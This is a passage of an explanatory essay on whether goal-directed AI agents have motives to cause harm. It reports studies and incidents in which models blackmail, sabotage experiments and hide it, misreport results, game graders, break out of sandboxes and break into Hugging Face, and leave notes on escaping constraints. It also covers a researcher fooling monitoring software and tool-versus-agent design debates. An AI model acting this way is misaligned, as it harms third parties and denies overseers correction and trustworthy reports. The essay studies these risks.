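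At least one case has also occurred outside a test. Lynch and colleagues report that a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an agent running in a harness called OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. It may well have been imitating the many aggrieved programmers on the web, but it publicly attacked a real person.

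### How a goal weighs against a harm

A blackmail rate measures how often a model chose the harmful action, but not why. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied what influences that choice in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which the model must either do the harm or lose the goal. The stakes ranged from short delays and routine disruptions to life-threatening injury and 100 deaths. They used only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 2024.

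First they asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms would be worse to commit, for every pair. The answers were consistent enough to place all the goals on one scale of importance and all the harms on one scale of severity. For 99% of the pairs of goals and 98% of the pairs of harms, the scale agreed with the model's direct answer. The researchers then put each conflict to the model in a few lines, with two lettered options, and read off the probabilities it gave to the two letters. They tried to predict the result with a simple rule:

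log-odds of choosing the harm ≈ a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing the harm to the probability of refusing. The numbers a, b and c are the same for every conflict. This rule explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts the researchers had held back, compared with 23% for the goals alone and 30% for the harms alone.

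This rule adds the effects of importance and severity, so a more important goal shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the harm is, but the change in probability can differ greatly. Suppose a mild harm starts at log-odds of −1, which is a 27% chance that the model will do it, and a grave one at −5, which is 0.7%. A more important goal that adds 2 to both would raise the first to 73% and the second to only 4.7%. The model would still almost always refuse to do the grave harm, but it would be about seven times as likely to do it as before. Under such a rule, a sufficiently important goal could outweigh any harm.

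This is close to the robot's calculation in the coffee errand. The goals that Anthropic and others used in their earlier tests fell near the middle of the importance scale, so a company could easily give an agent a more important one.

The researchers next wrote 94 of the conflicts up as short fictional scenes. If dramatic detail draws a model into playing the villain, the scenes should have made harm more likely. They made it much less likely, by a roughly constant amount on the log-odds scale, and mostly kept the order of the conflicts. For this model, at least, the story was not what produced the harmful choices. Changing how the model had to respond, and how much it had to work out first, also made a large difference:

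| How the model met the conflict | Harmful action |
|---|---|
| Chose one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Described its next step in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Made a tool call | 73.8% |
| Worked in a mailbox, with the relevant emails open and the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
| Worked in a mailbox, with the emails open but the option not spelled out | 25.4% |
| Worked in a mailbox and had to find the emails | 2.8% |

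The third row is the most relevant to the objection that a text generator only talks. Given the same facts, the model chose the harmful action far more often when it had to issue a command than when it had to describe what it would do. A company that tested the model only by asking it questions would underestimate the danger of connecting it to tools.

The last row looks reassuring until one separates two things:

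rate of harmful action = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

For the tool call, this is 0.869 × 0.849, or 0.738. In the hardest mailbox, the model neither did the harm nor refused in 84% of runs, usually because it hadn't reached a decision. In the other 16%, roughly 18% of the decisions were harmful. If every run had reached a decision and the decisions had split the same way, the rate of harm would have been about six times the reported 2.8%. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the runs, and it agreed with one of the researchers on 25 of the 30 they checked.

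A low rate may therefore mean that a model refuses to do harm, or that it isn't good enough at the job to find the opportunity. In the second case, the rate could rise as models improve. *TrustMI* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario on six openly available models. When given a goal and threatened with replacement, Qwen 3.5 27B took the harmful action in 76% of runs, and the other five never did. Those five may have declined, or they may not have noticed that Johnson's affair gave them leverage.

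Jaipersaud and Creager don't claim that their findings hold for other models. Training changes how much potential harm affects a model's choices, and the leading models of late 2026 have had a lot of training that a 2024 model lacked. The method should work on any model whose responses researchers can sample. Separating refusals from unfinished runs would improve nearly every test of this kind.

### Low rates in the newest models

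The newest models do much better on several of these tests. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that in Anthropic's controlled tests, Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, less often than earlier models did. Breaking out of a sandbox is much less serious than letting a man die, but it is a fair measure of whether a model will do something it shouldn't to finish its task.

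AISI has tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage research on AI safety. None of them started sabotage unprompted. When AISI placed them partway through an attempt at sabotage, Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. This fits the idea that an agent tends to stay in whatever role the record of its actions suggests.

Models that improve on a known test may still behave badly on a new one. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues found a scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research assistant, objected to an experiment that its team had approved. It interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though most of them sometimes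 did so openly. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce bad behaviour and adjusted the details to suit particular models, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but don't measure how common it is.

A more basic difficulty with low rates is that models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and agent work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

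If a model can recognise tests, its measured rate of harmful actions could be lower or higher than its rate in real use. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten, behaves perfectly in those, and does something harmful in 30% of the rest. Its measured rate will be 3%, but its rate in real use will be 30% if it never mistakes real work for a test. A model may also do harm in a test because it has concluded that nobody will get hurt, making the measured rate too high.

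Anthropic's 2025 study found signs of the first pattern. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real, it blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it decided the scenario was real and 6.5% of those in which it decided it was a test. But in the experiment on specially trained Qwen models, adding a statement that the deployment was real made no clear difference to the amount of blackmail. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference about as often when it mentioned a possible test (7 of 12 runs) as when it didn't (4 of 8).

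Awareness of being tested could affect the newest models' choices more often than it affected those of earlier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during its own audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed, or even whether they changed for the better. The complaint is reasonable, because without such an estimate nobody outside the company can tell how much of the newest models' improvement in tests would carry over to ordinary work.

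A model that believes it is in a simulation may still do harm. In the summer of 2026, AISI set Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connected, as was then its normal practice, and had switched off the safeguards used in the public version. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of these runs the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

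Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave bad arguments for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed, which counts against the charitable reading that it had made an honest mistake. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a real fault even when the model says in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation.

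XenoSpectrum says that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September. It gave the recent incidents in security tests as the reason.

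## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face also began in a test, which OpenAI was running to measure hacking skill, not to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, and the company did not link its agents to it until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days and examined about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

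### From a faulty test to a real company

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

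Many of the tasks were faulty. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% are impossible by the intended route, and OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of them, or 22%. Both figures can be right, since a model might sometimes reach a flag by another route. The agents rarely gave up. On 8 July one of them concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same internal server, and left a request for help where they could find it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 had joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

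About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This fits OpenAI's finding that its training runs had rewarded agents for getting around missing or broken tools.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without doing the hacking. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check their records to see how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the grader. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this did not improve their scores.

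The agents tried to build easier copies of the software they had to attack, to alter the records of their own actions, and to find out how the grader worked. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier attempts at such tests. On 10 July an agent found working login details that some Hugging Face users had exposed online. The next day the agents used these details and previously unknown security flaws to break in. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all.

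The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained access to some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Many of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the cause.

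### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI system label the motives in each agent's written reasoning. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
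| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

When the AI system had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) quotes METR and Redwood's answer that the agents could already produce the flags and mainly wanted to trick the grader. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because another agent's record could contain both a solution and clues about grading. Wijk and colleagues say the two reasons were often hard to tell apart.

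Nearly everything in the table leads back to passing a test. It includes neither hatred of Hugging Face nor a wish to survive. The interest in infrastructure and credentials matters most for the argument about instrumental reasons. Two thirds of these agents wanted access that might be generally useful, and agents often had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them. This is roughly what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and it happened on real systems without a researcher arranging it.

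The agents' aims mostly seem to have ended with the test, but one report suggests otherwise. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters, as quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, that an agent had left notes in OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were related to the attack. If they served no task, they would be better evidence of a lasting aim than the motives in the table.

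The agents also helped each other more than the figure of 21 suggests. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances. One got permission for such an experiment only on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Another hesitated because it still had a very large budget, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

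This is hard to reconcile with a survival drive, but it fits the calculation in the coffee errand. Several of these volunteers had already seen a calculated flag and expected the grader to disqualify them for it, so by their own estimate their chance of success, p, was close to zero. An agent that can't succeed gains nothing from staying on. That explains why they had little reason to stay on, but not why they worked for the others' success, which may have come from a habit of collaboration they learned in training.

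### How far to trust the figures

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, labelled the motives. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its labels in detail. They found that it often took the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, which could make the motives look better than they were. They also could not rule out that it had lied. The sample also covers only agents that joined at the peak, and those that started the attack may have had other reasons.

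However, the agents' actions, as well as the table, support the conclusion about the grader. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into ways of fooling the grader, which matches what the agents wrote. The exact numbers are much less certain.

OpenAI also had some control over what the investigators could study and publish. It set the period under study, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope left out the models' training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's network, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and it limited verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning to thirty, so some of the published reasoning is paraphrased. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without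 a note. They took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

### Agents that had doubts

In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 had often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test. The OpenAI agents seldom reasoned this way. Wijk and colleagues searched a sample of 10 to 30 records and found that agents often wrote that they were doing something nobody intended. They found none that considered the attack a legitimate part of the task. One agent explained why it was continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

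A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. A third had gained access to an email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and it dropped the idea. These agents evidently had some concern about deceiving a person, but too little about breaking into a company's servers. OpenAI found other agents that left the board, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

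Agents could also drop their doubts under pressure. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued, though no person had authorised anything. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but here the order came from another agent in the same test.

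About 1,200 agents used this board, and none of them alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records for agents that had considered it and found between three and six. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone, although they did not look for one. This gives companies a reason to doubt that their agents will report each other, although GPT-5.5 sometimes warned investors about a dishonest founder without being asked in the 2026 tests described earlier.

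The agents put a great deal of effort into concealment, nearly all of it to get past software, namely the grader and automatic security checks. About 7% of the records contain successful alterations, all of them small, obvious experiments. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to hide from people, but note that more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

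### How much depended on the setting

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". It had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the board. The test also lacked protections that OpenAI's customers' agents run with. OpenAI later found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than 100-fold under the harness and system prompt of the company's commercial products.

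This large effect supports Christiano's point that a prompt can redirect an agent, but it comes from preliminary experiments and is only a relative reduction. A hundredfold cut in 700 attackers would leave seven, and a single agent found the login details that the others used. The cut might also have kept the board from forming, which would make the benefit greater. Companies also test their strongest models before release, often with safeguards off, so the models that could do the most damage may be running without these protections.

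Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was not unusual but the models' abilities had changed. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during tests. Impossible tasks are also common in ordinary work, where files go missing and passwords expire, but few businesses would leave thousands of agents working on such a task for days without supervision.

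### Bad engineering or a motive

The blog Contraptions describes two extreme reactions to the incident. Some people saw the beginnings of a machine civilisation, with institutions and martyrs, while others saw an ordinary security failure with a badly built sandbox. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues for something close to the second view. She thinks basic engineering would have prevented the attack, and that talk of the models' autonomy or intent is a "convenient framing" that excuses the company while making its products look powerful.

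She has good evidence about the engineering. An internal team had noticed an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents moving through the network, and the staff decided that the test could continue. But poor engineering explains how the agents got out, not why they tried to. A well-built sandbox would have stopped them without removing whatever reason they had for trying.

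Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, calls malicious intent in a language model a "nonsensical notion" and says the danger comes from software that blindly carries out the model's plans. He may be right about malice, since the investigators describe none. But his account of the danger contradicts premise 3, because such software can act on the model's text without a person.

A reader quoted in Platformer took a stricter sceptical view: "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." The prompt did supply the goal. OpenAI has not published its wording, as Forlini notes, but Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions limited agents to the intended weakness and included a warning that any other approach would fail. The agents themselves therefore chose to attack another company to reach the goal, against their instructions. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer,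 replied that OpenAI is responsible for its models and does not fully control them. He attributes the attack to how companies train models to achieve objectives.

The incident is strong evidence against the objection's step from "no ends of its own" to "no motive to do harm". The agents had a narrow task set by somebody else. That task gave them reasons to break into a real company, and about 700 of them acted on those reasons. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called the attack a turning point, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot".

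The attack is much weaker evidence that such agents would injure anyone. The known harm was digital, the aim was a test score, and nothing suggests the agents reached any physical equipment. A few of them showed restraint over emails and deletions, which suggests they might have given more weight to a graver harm, but the investigation did not examine this.

Some people found it reassuring that the harm was mild. Scott Alexander, replying to the economist Tyler Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, compared this to deciding that a cancer can't be serious because its first symptom is a slight cough. The comparison works only if there is separate reason to expect the danger to grow. The agents' hacking ability has improved quickly, which is reason to expect more danger from hacking. But one attack on a website is little evidence about whether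 the agents would become more willing to hurt people.

### METR's assessment before the attack

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. *Landmark new METR report*, an 80,000 Hours interview about the report, divides the problem into motive, opportunity and means.

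METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises findings on the means and motives of AI agents. Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. When tasks were hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

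A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, and he disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught him almost immediately if it had also monitored his notes. METR therefore thinks this would be very hard for current models, because they have to do their difficult reasoning in writing.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

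The July attack fits this assessment fairly well. The agents overstepped their limits on hard tasks, and they misjudged their opponent so badly that they spent days on a check that did not exist. By pooling their work, they also achieved things that Wijk and colleagues doubt even a long-running agent could have done alone. OpenAI overlooked the board for more than a week. But after it began to investigate on 19 July, it connected its agents with the attack within a day, and by 23 July it had reported that nearly all work with that family of models was shut down. This timeline is weak evidence of how long agents could stay hidden if they tried, because these agents were mostly trying to fool a grader.

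## Whether capable AI could be limited to giving information

A sceptic can accept that today's agents steer towards goals and still defend the original argument as a proposal for how to build AI. Companies chose to train their models on tasks and connect them to tools. They could instead build systems that only work out answers or plans and show them to a person, who decides whether to act. Supporters call such systems tool AI. The idea and the main arguments against it are older than ChatGPT, so the past few years have tested both.

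### Google Maps as a model for AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, debated the idea by phone and email (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky developed his side of the argument in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part.

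His example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the result can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no score of its own that would rise if it tricked her. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work in much the same way:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
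2. Predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data.
3. Score the outcomes and pick the action that does best.
4. Show the user that action, its likely effects along the way and some alternatives.

An AI agent would choose an action and then carry it out. Programmers can usually separate these two steps, so Karnofsky argued that they can leave out the second. He said that describing a program that only chooses as wanting something is a "category error". If the program needed more data, it would explain what to collect and why, and a person would decide whether to collect it.

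Tallinn replied that one small program could turn such a tool into an agent. This "master" program would keep asking the tool what data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, such as reducing the oxygen in the atmosphere as far as possible, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world. He wrote that Google Maps would drive your car only if you connected the two, which was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

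The harness around a language model is the master program Tallinn described, and a competent programmer can write a basic one in an afternoon. Driverless taxis similarly connect a route planner to a car. Karnofsky was more accurate about the order of events. He doubted that powerful AI had to begin with a machine rewriting its own code, and early language models supported his view, since they were capable predictors that produced an answer and stopped.

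### The search inside the tool

Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He wrote that telling a machine only to make suggestions is "in the end, just more English", and that the difficulty comes in turning that instruction into a program. He said nobody had explained four parts of Karnofsky's sketch: how the program understands what the user wants, how it predicts the results of actions, how it finds good plans without trying every possible one, and how it explains those plans.

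He illustrated the planning problem with the Rubik's Cube. A program can calculate the result of any sequence of moves exactly, yet it took people 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A tool that could outdo human experts on such problems would have to do original research. Its answer would depend both on what the user had asked for and on which ideas its search could easily produce.

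Explaining is also harder than it looks. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If the program instead chose its answers only for good outcomes and not for accuracy, it might tell the patient something false that led him to do the right thing.

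In Google Maps, fixed code draws the map, and nothing selects the display for its effect on the driver. A language model writes the explanation as well as the plan, and if developers trained it on people's ratings, training has favoured explanations that people like. A chatbot without tools can't execute anything, as Karnofsky wanted, but training may still have partly shaped its words by their effect on readers. I think this is the strongest part of Yudkowsky's reply, because removing the tools doesn't remove that influence.

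A later dialogue, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, argues that the danger comes from the choice of plan. It is a fictionalised version of a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. He imagines a list of all the plans that might cure cancer. Most of those that would work involve gaining resources and power, and most ways of doing that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to fit them in many respects at once. Even an honest tool with no goals of its own, which only listed workable plans, would therefore list mostly bad ones.

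How much a human reviewer would help depends on the share of plans that are harmful. If a reviewer approves every good plan and catches 95% of the harmful ones, and half the plans are harmful, about 5% of the approved plans will be harmful. If 99% of the plans are harmful, 83% of the approved plans will be.

Wentworth's list may not describe real systems, though. A language model starts from the kinds of plans people have written down, rather than drawing evenly from all the plans that would work, and most written plans for curing cancer involve laboratories and clinical trials. Reinforcement learning then shifts the mix towards whatever scored well, including shortcuts that nobody wanted. So the share of harmful plans depends on a model's training, and nobody can work it out by counting possible plans.

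The researcher Richard Ngo, who apparently wrote the first reply to the dialogue, points out that the argument has the same form whether the task is to win at chess, prove the Riemann hypothesis, cure cancer or take over the galaxy. A chess program searches through plans without threatening anyone, so the argument needs an account of where the danger starts. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo guessed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would be safe. Curing cancer involves the real world much more, and nobody has shown whether that task would be safe.

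Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a tool's plans. If it produced a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, they might have to trust that the protein would fold correctly. One reply is to use tools mainly where checking is easy. For example, a simple program can verify a formal proof line by line, no matter what kind of system wrote it. This kind of checking works for much of mathematics and some engineering, but for hardly any advice on running a company or a country.

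### What agents gain by acting

Even a safe tool AI might lose out to agents. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more profitable and more intelligent than tools.

The economic argument starts from the time a person takes to approve an AI system's work, which becomes a larger share of the total as the system gets faster. If a job needs 60 minutes of the system's time and 6 minutes of a person's, dropping the approval saves 9% of the total. If a newer system does its part in 3 minutes, the approval takes two thirds of the total, and dropping it makes the work three times as fast.

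People may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where players may consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Users also mostly want results. Someone who asks Google Maps for directions wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving.

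These claims about markets have proved correct. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, collects some of the companies' statements from 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, Microsoft built its developer conference around agents, and Google announced one that could learn a task from a single demonstration. These statements were partly sales talk, but the products did come out, and millions of people have now set up personal agents. Dario Amodei, who joined Karnofsky and Tallinn's phone call in 2011, runs one of the companies that sell agents.

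Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system that chooses its own data can learn far more from each piece. To find the temperature at which a drug spoils, to within a thousandth of the possible range, a chemist would need roughly a thousand results from random temperatures. A system that picks each temperature based on the last result can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and surpassed people only after playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only communicate, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool.

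This argument is convincing about ability but much less so about danger, because Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of a photograph to examine again. Making that choice gives the network no reason to disable an off switch. AlphaGo's practice games changed nothing outside a simulated board. The argument applies to physical harm only where learning requires real-world experiments, as it did when GPT-5 designed mixtures for Ginkgo's laboratory. In such cases a person can often approve each round without adding much delay, since the experiments take much longer than the approval.

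### When the best advice is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that if a user asks a tool AI how best to achieve a goal, the best plan for almost any goal is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This is because the tool is one of the resources available to the user, and it may be cleverer than anyone the user could hire. The plan need not be explicit about this. It might only involve getting people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

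One commenter objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would do just that, as Google Maps gives directions to the place you ask for. Armstrong answered that the suggested plan could still be to build an agent. He conceded that he could show this only for a toy case, and that the real question was how far it generalised.

The modest version of Armstrong's claim is already true. If the cheese wholesaler asked a chatbot how to keep her stores cold overnight, "put an agent in charge" would be reasonable advice, and the chatbot could help her set one up. This doesn't show that the chatbot is motivated to become an agent, which is what Armstrong's title suggests. A program can rank a plan highly without having any motive to get the user to adopt it. Armstrong's further worry, that the tool might hide this part of the plan, applies only if its training rewarded getting plans adopted.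 The spread of agents since 2023 isn't evidence of that, because people built them openly and for their own reasons.

### Many services with narrow jobs

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, suggests another way to do without a general-purpose agent. It describes a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources and then delivers the result. One service might design a circuit and another test the design. Some would develop new services, so the collection could improve quickly and eventually do anything a general AI could, although no part of it had a long-term goal. Gwern summarises Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically despite the advantages of agency.

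That forecast looks doubtful so far. Companies have mostly trained general models and used the same one to translate a letter, write code and plan a holiday. But they often run those models as separate short jobs, which is fairly close to what Drexler wanted. Limiting the models in this way removes some of the reasons a model might have to do harm.

Such limits failed in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on a single task, but describing the task narrowly wasn't enough to keep the agents apart. A system of Drexler's kind would therefore need engineers to enforce the boundaries between its parts.

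### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to change how AI systems are trained. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares its project, Scientist AI, to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

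*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which is built around a Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but they are for which words come next.

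Before training, software sorts the source material into facts and "communication acts". Measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, meaning that a certain person wrote certain words at a certain time. If a character in a story declares that nobody will ever switch it off, a language model learns to continue the speech, whereas the Predictor is supposed to learn only that somebody wrote it and to look for an explanation.

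Training then moves the Predictor towards

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement, x is the question's context and D is the fixed set of training data. The right-hand side is the probability an ideal reasoner would give to y, starting from reasonable assumptions and taking all the data into account. For hard questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof. The Predictor estimates whether these are true and averages over them to reach a better answer.

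Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor disinterested because nothing that happens after it gives an answer may affect its training. This rule is meant to remove the incentive that favoured a bank run in the earlier example, and ordinary pretraining on old text already satisfies much of it. The rule also applies when developers choose between versions, so they may not keep whichever Predictor led to the happiest customers, which a company under commercial pressure would find hard to follow.

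### Checking answers and actions

The Predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, ordinary software asks it how likely some specified harm would be if the answer went out, and how likely the same harm would be if the system stayed silent. It then compares the two:

excess risk = ln[h₁ / (1 − h₁)] − ln[h₀ / (1 − h₀)]

Here h₁ is the chance of harm after an answer and h₀ is the chance after silence. If h₁ exceeds h₀ by more than a set threshold, the system declines to answer. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction. The table adds an assumed 1% risk of harm after silence and two other cases.

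| Chance of harm after silence | Chance of harm after an answer | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 4.6 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.8 |

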